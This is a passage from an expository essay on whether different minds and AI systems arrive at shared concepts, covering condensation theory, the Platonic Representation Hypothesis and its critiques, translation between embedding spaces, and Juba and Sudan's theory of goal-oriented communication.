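Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows categories to overlap and to contain one another. The alignment researcher Abram Demski explains it with an information desk, where a clerk looks up the answers to visitors' questions in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential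 equations, so the equations belong in a notebook with both tags. If each subject's notebook had its own copy, the clerk would fetch the equations twice for a visitor who asked about both.

In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latent variables. The latent variables tagged with an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it. A question's score is the total entropy of the latent variables that the clerk fetches. If one variable has all of another's tags and more, the clerk always fetches it along with the other, so the narrower variable contributes only the information it adds. The score can never be less than the entropy of the answer. Eisenstat calls the scheme a perfect condensation when the score equals that minimum for every possible set of questions.

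For example, suppose the observables are three drinks. Every evening a bartender tosses one coin to choose gin or rum and another to choose tonic or cola. Drinks 1 and 2 contain both the spirit and the mixer, while drink 3 contains only the spirit. A separate toss for each drink decides whether it gets ice. The table shows how many bits it takes to store the evening's drinks in three different ways. The third way uses a notebook for the spirit with all three tags, a notebook for the mixer with tags 1 and 2, and a separate notebook for each drink's ice.

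| Question | Minimum | One notebook per drink | One notebook for everything | Spirit, mixer and ice separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Drink 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Drinks 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Drinks 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three drinks | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The last scheme is a perfect condensation. A single notebook compresses the data just as well, to five bits in total, but the clerk has to fetch the whole notebook to answer any question.

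*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that the waste always has two parts. One is dependence between the notebooks that isn't explained by the wider ones. With one notebook per drink, the notebooks for drinks 1 and 2 both record the spirit and the mixer, which wastes two bits. The other is the uncertainty that remains about the notebooks' contents once you know the answer. With a single notebook, someone who asks about drink 3 also gets the mixer and the ice in the other two drinks, which wastes three bits.

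### Why efficient schemes match

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. According to *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), Eisenstat proved that their latent variables then correspond in the following sense. Given the tags on any one of Alice's variables, the collection of all her variables with at least those tags determines Bob's collection for the same tags, and his determines hers.

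The variables may not match one by one. Bob might record whether the mixer is the usual one for that evening's spirit (tonic for gin, cola for rum) instead of recording the mixer itself. This takes one bit, as Alice's version does, and his scheme is still perfect. Nobody could work out the mixer from this variable alone, but anyone who reads it also reads the variable for the spirit, and the two together determine the mixer.

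The reason for the match is similar to the reason two natural latents match. In a perfect condensation, any one observable determines every latent variable that has its tag. You can tell Alice's spirit and mixer from drink 1 alone, so Bob's notebooks with tag 1 must determine them. The same is true of drink 2 and his notebooks with tag 2. In a perfect condensation, these two sets of notebooks are also independent once you know the notebooks they share. So the notebooks with both tags must determine the spirit and mixer.

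Eisenstat has a more general theorem for schemes that are only nearly perfect. Some of the information in one of Alice's concepts may be in neighbouring variables in Bob's scheme, so she may have to consult a slightly larger set of them. The remaining uncertainty depends on how far Bob's variables are from the ideal pattern of independence.

### How condensation compares with natural latents

Both theories assume that the agents share a set of observables and make the same predictions about them. Natural latents work best when the observables have a single thing in common. The three drinks in the example have no natural latent because the mixer connects only the first two, as flavour does with the three doughnuts. Condensation treats the spirit and the mixer as two concepts with different scopes.

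Gillen and Chiang show how to convert between natural latents and condensations. You can turn a natural latent into a condensation by giving the latent every tag and adding one notebook for each observable, which at most doubles the error. In the other direction, all the variables in a condensation that have more than one tag together form a weak natural latent. You can recover it from all the observables except any one, but perhaps not from each alone. In the example, it consists of the spirit and the mixer, and you can still identify both if you miss one of the three drinks. You get an ordinary natural latent if you choose a set of observables with no finer structure inside it, such as drinks 1 and 2.

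Gillen and Chiang conclude that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation. The condensation theorem covers more cases but guarantees less about each variable. Two natural latents determine each other on their own, while a narrow variable in a condensation may match only in combination with the wider ones.

Condensation also helps with colour and strength. If the dyes and bases vary independently from one bar to the next, a perfect condensation has four shared variables, one for each dye and one for each base. The customer and the barman would then agree on the possible categories, but a strong blue drink belongs to two of them, so pointing at it would still be ambiguous. If the barman's picture showed a weak blue drink and the customer still said yes, the customer would have to mean "blue".

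### Demski's reading and the replies

Demski sees condensation as a step towards a general theory of how to organise data. The shortest program that produces some data may be unintelligible, because a program can be short without keeping separate matters apart. Condensation favours sorting information into pieces that people can use separately, and if two people do this well, they can translate between their concepts. Demski suggests treating the activity inside a neural network as the observables and condensing it into parts that people can interpret.

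He also points out that some data have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. One example is two coin tosses plus a third observable, whether the coins match. Any two of these observables determine the third, but no two share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. Separate notebooks need three bits to answer a visitor who asks about all three observables, although two bits would be enough.

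Demski finds the rules of the information desk artificial too. Visitors must ask several questions at once, and clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. He thinks the main justification for these rules is that they lead to good results. If clerks could choose what to fetch, they could store a separate compressed answer to every possible combination of questions, and shared concepts would serve no purpose. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, which might make shared concepts useful again. The theory also ignores how much computation it takes to use a notebook.

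One reader objected that a notebook for each question would always be "perfect", which would make the theory useless as an account of concepts. This is wrong because, as the table shows, that scheme is wasteful as soon as a visitor asks about two drinks. Another reader doubted that different kinds of AI system organise data in the same way, and complained that such mathematical theories rely on questionable assumptions and leave out computation. Demski replied that the theorem is some evidence of common structure because it proves that such structure exists under certain conditions. That is fair, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often real data meet those conditions.

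### Concepts that need many observations

A perfect condensation must reveal each latent variable in a single observable, which is a strict requirement. Gillen and Chiang test the theory on 36 points that form two pairs of clusters. A model that predicts each point from all the previous ones is perfectly efficient for the whole set but inefficient for most questions about only some of the points. A model with separate variables for the clusters' shape, the position of each pair and the centre of each cluster does much better. It still isn't perfect, because one point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

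In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat relaxes the requirement. In an "almost perfect" condensation, you can nearly recover each latent variable from any sufficiently large share of the observables it contributes to. The latent variables must also be few, and nearly independent given the ones above them. If each variable also contributes to a clearly different set of observables, two such condensations should match variable by variable. Without that last condition, a small set of one agent's variables still determines each of the other's.

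Eisenstat's example is a bag of biased dice. Each observable is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, and every die contributes to many of these sums. One sum gives little information about either die, but the biases can be inferred from many sums together. He calls the example somewhat artificial and would like better ones. The connection between the relaxed conditions and efficient storage is also less clear. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* proves that a scheme with efficient retrieval meets the conditions on recovery and independence, but the reverse requires a stronger assumption about recovery.

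Ordinary visual scenes may not meet even the relaxed conditions. Suppose one latent variable describes the rough shape of a tree and another describes one of its branches. If the branch is just a twig, the variables are easy to separate, because you can infer the tree's shape without looking at the twig. But if the branch makes up a third of the tree, you can't infer the shape without looking at the branch, and the variables become hard to separate.

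A random walk is an even simpler difficult case. Every minute, a walker steps left or right depending on a coin toss. Alice summarises the day by the walker's position at noon, then at the middle of the morning and of the afternoon, and so on. Bob does the same but first splits the day at twenty to twelve. Both schemes have the right pattern of independence, since once the walker's position at the cut is known, the earlier path gives no further information about the later one. But Alice's noon position may not be among Bob's main variables, and he can only estimate it from several of his own. Eisenstat thinks a correspondence between each variable and a few of the other agent's may be the most we can expect here, and leaves open whether a better theorem exists.

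## Do separately trained systems in fact arrive at the same concepts?

The theorems on natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two agents' concepts must match, but they don't establish how often real learners meet those conditions. Researchers can look for a match directly by training systems separately and comparing the results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name alludes to Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of objects on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and a system that learned enough from either would infer the same objects behind them.

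Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than those that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models trained only on text, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which things were alike. Huh and colleagues suggest that a network with more tasks to perform has fewer ways to perform them all, and that a larger network is more likely to contain the best solution. They concede that systems with different senses may never agree completely, since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

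### Neighbours and distances

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Two networks' lists can't be compared number by number, because they may have different lengths and the order of the numbers is arbitrary. Researchers therefore compare the relations among the embeddings. Suppose, for simplicity, that two systems each use a single number, and give these positions to the same six pictures:

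| | Strawberry | Cherry | Poodle | Spaniel | Bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 21 |

One method is to find each picture's k nearest neighbours in both systems and calculate the fraction they share. With k = 1, the two systems agree perfectly, because both put the strawberry next to the cherry, the poodle next to the spaniel and the bus next to the lorry. Another method compares the geometry of the whole space, for example by correlating the 15 distances between pictures in one system with those in the other. Identical geometry would give a correlation of 1, but here it is only 0.38, because System A puts the dogs near the fruit and System B puts them near the vehicles.

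To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give pictures to the first and their captions to the second. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia and looked at the ten nearest neighbours of each. The agreement they reported was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models, which means the two share between one and two of every ten neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01.

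### How much of the agreement is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that the whole-space measures give a positive score even to unrelated sets of random numbers, and that the score rises with the length of the embeddings. Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match closely by luck. Larger models tend to have longer embeddings and more layers, so they could appear to converge even if they didn't.

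Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has a random one, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only 5% of them exceed, and rescale the real score s so that τ counts as zero:

corrected score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, a raw score of 0.46 looks respectable, but if shuffled captions can reach 0.40, the corrected score is only 0.10.

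They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a standard whole-space measure correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in the measure with model size. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Paired models also placed the same items near each other, but not at matching distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

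However, their comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the whole-space measures are global and depend on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. To compare global relations without comparing distances, it finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items in each system, then checks which links the two systems share. In the table above, both systems link the six pictures in the same order, so all five links are the same. But the link from cherry to poodle has length 3 in System A and 15 in System B, while the link from spaniel to bus has length 15 in System A and 3 in System B.

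Real models showed a similar pattern. After the same correction for chance, agreement on these links generally rose with model size, as agreement on neighbours did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the two systems. Under their mildest penalty, a link twice as long in one system as in the other counts half, and the neighbour score kept 86% of its value. Under the next, such a link counts about a thousandth, and the score kept 39%. The global score fell almost identically. A harsher penalty is bound to lower the scores, but the improvement with model size also faded, which did not have to happen. So larger models seem to agree more on which things go together, both locally and globally, rather than on how far apart they are.

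Another problem is that 1,024 pictures is a small collection. If it contains only two cars, both models will match them because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that the score of 0.135 fell to 0.008 when they searched 15 million pictures. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in such large collections, so agreement was still possible in the larger search.

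The agreement between vision and language held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always containing 1% of the pictures. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are broad categories. You and colleagues used the same 1,024 pairs, so their result has the same limitation. Agreement limited to broad categories is roughly what one would expect if natural latents explain it, since a photograph and its caption usually both reveal that there is a car but seldom both reveal its angle.

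More detailed captions narrowed the gap between vision and language models, but only up to about 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model organise fine details differently, rather than merely lacking some of each other's information. They describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the worlds that different animals perceive. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, better scores on reasoning tests no longer came with closer agreement with vision models.

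Coarse agreement can still be useful, because a speaker can refer to strawberries if the system groups them together. But a speaker who wants a real strawberry and not a plastic one needs agreement on finer distinctions, and the evidence for that agreement is the weakest.

### Translation without paired examples

If two systems have similar enough geometry, we may be able to translate between them without any examples known to match. Suppose that fruit, dogs and vehicles form three unlabelled clusters in each system, and that the distances between the clusters are 3, 4 and 5 in both. Only one way of matching the clusters preserves these distances, so anyone who knows which cluster is fruit in one system can find it in the other. If all three distances were equal, six matchings would fit equally well. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and many clusters, which makes such ties less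 likely.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn passages of text into embeddings. They took a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage in both sets, and trained a translator to meet three main requirements:

- A second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return roughly the original.
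- Relations among embeddings should survive translation.

In one test, dropping any of these requirements reduced the success rate from 91% to about zero.

To measure success, they translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 genuine embeddings belonged to the same passage. It did in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The range was the same for models with different base networks, which almost never matched without translation. Some of the best results came from models built on the same base network, but these are uninformative because such models matched 99–100% of the time without translation.

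The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar material such as medical records, where the success rate between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. It also needed a lot of data. In one test, cutting one model's embeddings from a million to 50,000 lowered the success rate from 92% to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues used the best of several attempts.

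Text models all learn from the same kind of material, so translating between images and text is a harder test. In October 2026, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, reported a method that works in four steps:

1. Sort each system's embeddings into 30 clusters.
2. Match the two sets of clusters so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible. Repeat this with 30 random samples and average the results.
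3. Use the average to guess which caption goes with each image, and find the rotation of one space that brings the guessed pairs closest together.
4. Apply the rotation, guess again and find a better rotation. Repeat this 100 times.

They measured the share of wrong captions that were closer to an image than the right one. Across 21 pairs of vision and language models, this share averaged 15%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Among 1,000 captions, the right one would therefore rank about 155th on average. With CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images with their captions, the right one would usually rank first or second. So the translation finds the right sort of caption but rarely the exact one. It also sorted photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance. When the images and captions came from different collections, so that the training data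 contained no true pairs, the error rose only from 15% to 24%.

The method worked best for models with similar geometry and failed when the geometry wasn't similar. But researchers normally need known pairs to measure that similarity, and Schnaus and colleagues have no reliable way to tell from unpaired data alone whether a translation will succeed. People trying to translate an alien's concepts this way might get an answer and not know whether to believe it. A few known pairs would help a great deal. With 20 pairs, the new method matched or beat five of seven earlier methods that had 1,000.

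The same approach works between people. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (May 2026), Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. They trained a separate encoder for each person to turn the scans into embeddings, so that repeated viewings of the same photograph produced similar embeddings. They then looked for rotations that would translate one person's embeddings into another's, using only photographs that the other person had not seen.

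They tested the rotations on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the translation picked out another person's response to the same photograph 78% of the time, where chance is 0.2%. Fitting all eight people into one common space raised this to 82%, and training on known pairs gave up to 89%. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from the encoders, which all had the same design. Translating from vision models to human brains was much less accurate. Even with known pairs, the best model reached 51%, or 29% if the translation could only rotate the space. So the success between people is stronger evidence that human brains are alike than that any mind would arrive at the same concepts.

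### A proof for one kind of training

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) proved that certain systems must converge. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of the same scene. Training brings the embeddings of each pair together, while another requirement prevents the network from giving every input the same embedding.

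Suppose the world contains four equally common scenes, two with dogs and two with buses. In each training pair, the second input shows the same scene as the first 50% of the time, the other scene of the same kind 40% of the time, and each scene of the other kind 5% of the time. If the embedding is a single number, the best embedding gives both dog scenes one value and both bus scenes the negative of that value. This holds for both photographs and captions, because the best embedding depends only on how often the scenes occur together. A vision system and a language system trained on such pairs would therefore learn the same embedding, except that the signs might be reversed.

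The general theorem says that such systems learn the same embedding up to a rotation, which can include a reflection. It makes these assumptions:

- All the systems observe one world with a finite number of states.
- Each kind of input captures the state of the world completely, so different states never look the same.
- Training pairs connect the same states equally often in every system.
- Each system finds the best possible embedding for the full distribution of pairs, and that embedding is unique up to rotation.

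The last assumption can fail even in the small example. If the embedding has two numbers, the second can distinguish either the two dog scenes or the two bus scenes, and both choices are equally good. One system might then learn to tell the dog scenes apart and the other the bus scenes, although both would still separate dogs from buses. For one type of JEPA, Balestriero and LeCun prove that the best embedding is unique whenever there is no such tie at the cutoff.

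They also prove a limit on how far two systems can differ when their training pairs don't quite match:

average mismatch ≤ (2√2 / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

K₁ and K₂ are tables of how often each system's pairs connect any two states, adjusted for how common the states are. ‖K₁ − K₂‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The gap δ measures how clearly the last pattern the embedding includes stands out from the first one it omits. When δ is small, slightly different pairs can lead to quite different embeddings.

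The choice of training pairs therefore matters a lot. Two people's captions of a scene have little in common except the scene itself, but two fragments of one caption also share its wording. A system trained on fragments may use part of its embedding for wording, which has no counterpart in a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun argue that language models have a similar problem, because they learn to predict the next word from earlier words in the same document. This part of the argument is informal, but their experiments support it. To reach the same agreement with a vision model, a system trained on different captions of the same image needed 42 times fewer training samples than one trained to predict the next word.

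Their best text system scored 0.184 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, ahead of a language model 660 times its size, which scored 0.154. At 0.184, the text and vision systems shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours, but they would share all ten if the theorem's assumptions held exactly. The proof explains well what could make systems agree, but it does not show that existing systems largely do.

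### The objection from human data

All these systems learned from data that people selected. People mostly photograph things they can see, at a scale that interests them, and write captions about things they have words for. A vision model and a language model might both group dogs together because people photograph dogs and talk about them, not because every mind would find the category useful. A mind that learned about the world from sonar or chemical traces, or from events lasting a millionth of a second, might divide it into quite different categories. Satellite images and medical scans make the data more varied, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them.

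*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection, that agreement may show only that models have learned the same statistical structure in their observations, or even some of the same accidental correlations. The shuffling test answers the worry about accidental correlations fairly well. It doesn't rule out that the shared structure comes from human choices, because shuffling the captions destroys that structure too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It notes that the mathematical argument of Huh and colleagues assumes that every sensor preserves all distinctions between events, but cameras and captions always lose some.

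The JEPA theorem makes the same assumption about sensors. Its assumption about training pairs matters just as much, because someone or something has to decide which observations belong together. In Balestriero and LeCun's largest experiments, each web image came with its original description and two captions that an AI system generated from the image. Those captions reflect what people, and systems trained on human data, tend to describe. A creature that cared only about heat might pair a sleeping dog with a warm engine, and the theorem would not guarantee that it shared our concept of a dog.

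Some evidence does not depend on human descriptions. Schnaus and colleagues applied their method to two kinds of measurement from blood cells: which genes were active, and which parts of the DNA were accessible. Without known pairs, the method placed an average of only 9% of the wrong cells closer than the right one, compared with 50% by chance. This is evidence against the view that systems agree only because they copy human language. It is weaker evidence against the broader objection, because both sets of data came from the same sample of cells and the same laboratory methods.

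Simulated environments allow more control. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests systems that learn to predict the same environment and reports some convergence, though the systems' architecture limits it. Human captions can't explain that result, but a shared environment and similar learning methods might. To separate these causes, researchers could train identical networks in simulated worlds with different physical laws, and different networks in the same world with different sensory inputs. If the world produces the agreement, the different networks should agree strongly and the identical ones weakly. If the network design produces it, the pattern should reverse.

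A more direct test would use a machine that collected its own data through senses people lack, without anyone choosing what it recorded. For example, a drifting underwater vehicle could learn from sonar and chemical sensors alone. Researchers could then compare its embeddings with a vision model's, using sonar recordings and photographs taken at the same moment. They would need a very large number of these pairs, and a correction for chance agreement, to tell whether the two systems agreed on fine distinctions and not just on the difference between fish and rock. Brain recordings from distantly related animals would also be more informative than recordings from eight people, and would bear on whether anyone could translate animal communication without a dictionary.

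If translation without pairs succeeded in such a test, that would be strong evidence against the objection. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the search can miss a match that exists. Researchers would have to try again with known pairs before concluding that the two systems had different concepts.

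## Can two parties with no common language come to understand each other?

Two parties who meet without an interpreter have only the messages they send each other, whereas researchers who compare two systems' embeddings can look inside both. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), the computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan asked what such a pair could achieve. They imagine an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacting a human, Bob, by radio. A computer can use a new printer only after someone who understands both machines has written a driver, and Juba and Sudan also wanted to know whether the machines could manage without one.

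Juba and Sudan count a conversation between Alice and Bob as a success if Bob gets what he wants from it. They reject the more obvious test, whether Bob translates Alice's messages as a bilingual would, because he could fail it and never find out. Suppose he takes her word for "left" to mean "right", her word for "clockwise" to mean "anticlockwise", and so on for all such words. Unless something exposes the mistake, everything Alice says will still make sense to him.

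### Finding a factor of 91

Suppose Bob can multiply but can't factorise, and he wants a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91. He sends 91 pulses, and Alice replies with four signals: long, short, long, long. Bob guesses that this is a binary number, but he doesn't know which signal stands for 1 or which end to read from. That leaves four interpretations:

| "Long" means | Read from | Number | Divides 91? |
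|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the start | 1011 = 11 | No |
| 1 | the end | 1101 = 13 | Yes |
| 0 | the start | 0100 = 4 | No |
| 0 | the end | 0010 = 2 | No |

Bob keeps the second interpretation, because 13 × 7 = 91. He doesn't have to trust Alice. A wrong interpretation can waste his time, but it can't leave him with a wrong answer, because he checks every answer by multiplying.

If Bob had asked about 35 instead, Alice might have replied "long, short, long", which reads as 5 in either direction. Bob would have gotten his factor without learning which direction Alice writes her numbers in.

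### When trial and error works

In general, an interpretation is a program that puts Bob's question into a form Alice responds to and turns her replies into an answer. Bob can run every possible program for a short time, then for longer, until one produces an answer that passes his check.

This can't work if Alice never replies. Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful if some efficient strategy would get Bob the right answer with probability at least two-thirds, whatever the two have said to each other before. The last condition excludes an Alice who stops speaking after Bob's first mistake, which he is bound to make. It also excludes an Alice who knows all the answers but secretly tosses a coin before each question to decide whether to swap "yes" and "no". Bob can't use her answers without knowing how the coins fell.

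Bob also needs a way to check his progress, which Juba, in *Compatibility among Diversity*, calls sensing. A sensing function takes what Bob can observe and signals whether he has reached his goal. It needs two properties:

- Safety: it signals success only when Bob has succeeded, apart from very rare errors.
- Viability: with each partner, some efficient strategy makes it signal success.

Suppose Bob controls a warehouse robot remotely and wants it to move a parcel. A camera that shows the parcel at its destination is safe. If a shelf blocks the view, the camera can still be viable, as long as Bob can get the robot to move the shelf. A light that is always on would be viable but not safe, and one that never comes on would be safe but not viable.

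The main theorem concerns goals that Bob can reach once and then stop. For any set of partners, a single strategy succeeds with all of them if and only if some sensing function is safe for the whole set and viable with each partner in it. If such a function exists, Bob can try strategies until it indicates success. Conversely, a strategy that succeeds with every partner has to stop at the right moment, so its stopping is itself a safe and viable signal. *A theory of goal-oriented communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2012) extended this work to goals that never end, such as keeping a network running. Sensing still helps there, but it isn't always necessary, because Bob may fail any finite number of times.

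Juba and Sudan show that Bob can't check less carefully even if he knows that Alice is helpful. They construct an Alice who misleads Bob on every question short enough for him to ask, but answers honestly when a question begins with a long enough string of zeros. She is helpful by their definition, because someone who began their questions with those zeros would get the right answers.

Their first paper is about yes-or-no questions that Bob can't answer alone. Bob can't check a bare "yes" from Alice as easily as he can check a factor. Suppose a friend says that two colas taste different, and you can't tell them apart. You can test this by repeatedly pouring one at random, out of sight, and asking your friend which it is. Someone who was only guessing would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof.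 Such proofs exist for exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Juba and Sudan prove that Bob can solve the hardest problems in this class with any Alice who is helpful for them, and that no strategy works with every helpful Alice for a problem outside it.

### The cost of a password

Trial and error is slow. There are about a million 20-bit programs, and each extra bit doubles the number, so Bob's search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program that works.

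Juba and Sudan prove that no cleverer method avoids this long search in general, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard. Suppose Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular string of k bits. She is still helpful, because a Bob who knew the password would succeed. But a wrong guess gets no reply, so Bob learns only that it was wrong. If he gives up early, an Alice with an untried password would have stayed silent throughout, so any correct answer he then gave would be one he could have found without her. At one guess per second, trying every 40-bit password would take about 35,000 years.

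Some passwords exist to keep people out, but others do so by accident. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, mention printers that expect each file to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". The engineers who chose that string considered it a natural way to start a file. To model this, Juba and Sudan let Q(u) be the weight that Alice's designers gave to each way u of addressing her, and P(u) the weight that Bob gives it. The agreement between them is:

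α = Σ min(P(u), Q(u))

Suppose Bob expects 60% of partners to use English and 40% French, while Alice's designers expected 90% of users to write in Spanish and 10% in French. These expectations overlap only on French, so their agreement, α, is 10%. If Alice deals efficiently with the users her designers had in mind, the time Bob needs grows only polynomially with 1/α. So even when success depends on achieving a goal rather than on sharing meaning, Bob needs a prior that overlaps with his partner's, as Xu and Tenenbaum's learners did.

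Bob can also save time if he gets more information from each failure. In *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, Juba and Vempala consider a case where the correct answer to each message is a string of bits computed from the message by a linear rule Bob doesn't know. If the strings are 20 bits long and he hears only "right" or "wrong", he may make more than 500,000 mistakes. If each "wrong" also identifies one incorrect bit, he makes at most 400.

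### What success leaves open

Juba and Sudan say that Bob's success doesn't show he has learned Alice's language. In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan gives the example of a traveller who asks for directions in a city where nobody speaks the traveller's language. The traveller can try one interpretation after another until one leads to the destination. But most words in the local language never come up when people give directions, so the traveller can't learn them this way.

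Even the words the two parties do use may remain ambiguous. When Alice sends 13, she may mean "13 divides 91", "91 things fit into 13 equal rows" or "this is the number that satisfies Bob". Bob gets his factor in each case. Juba cites Quine's argument about translation as a reason not to attempt more than this, and says the theory avoids the question of what messages mean.

That choice is reasonable for printers and factors, where Bob can check everything he cares about. In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2008), Juba and Sudan distinguish goals about the world from goals about only what Bob can observe. They show that a strategy can achieve a goal about the world with every helpful partner only if achieving some goal about Bob's observations guarantees it. A webcam that can't distinguish a plastic strawberry from a real one offers no such guarantee. The person who wanted a strawberry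 on the pedestal could try every interpretation of the machine's signals and still settle on one that produces a plastic strawberry.

### Lincos

Bob learns by sending messages and seeing what comes back. A conversation with a distant planet could take many years per reply, so the mathematician Hans Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, designed a language that a listener could learn without asking anything. He called it Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, and published it as a book in 1960. Like Minsky, he expected aliens to know arithmetic, so the first messages use radio pulses to stand for numbers:

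· · · · POF · · RIK · · · · · ·

A listener who receives the message "4 POF 2 RIK 6", where POF and RIK stand for unfamiliar signals, might conclude that POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". But Freudenthal points out that POF could mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". More sums like this wouldn't show which reading is right, because a + b = c is true exactly when a = c − b. His solution is to introduce one word at a time, starting with messages like "4 RIK 4".

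This is better, but RIK could still mean "is at most" or "divides" instead of "equals", because every number is at most itself and divides itself. The size principle would help a listener who assumed that the examples were a random sample. With the numbers from 1 to 10, 55 pairs fit "is at most" and only 10 fit "equals", so five examples would favour "equals" by about 5,000 to 1.

The next steps build on these words. Bruno Bassi surveys the book in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* and describes many of these steps.

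| Idea | How Lincos introduces it |
|---|---|
| Binary numerals | Three pulses, "equals", 11 |
| Variables | 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, then 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, and eventually 3 + A = A + 3 |
| "And so on" | The endless digits of a repeating fraction |
| Questions | "?x x + 2 = 7", followed by x = 5 |
| Seconds | A long signal with a number proportional to its length |

The lesson on seconds is convincing because listeners can time the signal with their own clocks. Human behaviour is harder to teach, as Freudenthal acknowledges. He stages conversations between characters who can only talk, at first only about mathematics. In one of Bassi's examples, Ha asks Hb which x makes 4x equal 10. Hb answers "10/4" and then "1/4", and Ha says "Mal" each time. When Hb answers "5/2", Ha says "Ben".

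Ha rejects 10/4 with "Mal" although it is correct, so "Mal" can't mean "false". Freudenthal wants the listener to conclude that "Mal" means "bad" and "Ben" means "good". But "try again" and "you may stop" fit this conversation equally well, as do "not in simplest form" and "in simplest form". The listener also has to realise that this is a kind of play, with characters who want things from one another. Lincos later relies on these words to teach promises, obligations and manners. For example, a character learns that "May I ask you to do this?" is more polite than "I want you to do this". Listeners with no manners of their own might learn which sentence is called more polite without understanding why it matters.

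Bassi notes that listeners would need mental states and experience of communication like ours, and Freudenthal openly assumes that their minds are like ours. The lessons become more convincing when they return to physics. Lincos defines its unit of length using the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, which listeners could measure for themselves.

Juba and Sudan object that Freudenthal never defines what a listener must be like or how many examples are enough, so nobody can prove that Lincos would work. They suggest that a one-way message could contain a puzzle and its solution. The sender picks a secret number x and a rule f that is easy to apply but very hard to reverse, then sends f, the result f(x), and finally x with the steps of the calculation. The result looks random until x arrives and the listener can compute it from f and x. This would be good evidence that the sender was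 intelligent, but it would not teach the listener concepts such as promises or manners.

### Translating without parallel texts

Unlike Freudenthal's messages, whale communication isn't designed to be easy for us to decode. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when a computer could learn to translate from recordings alone, with no examples of correct translations. They belong to Project CETI, which aims to translate sperm whale communication.

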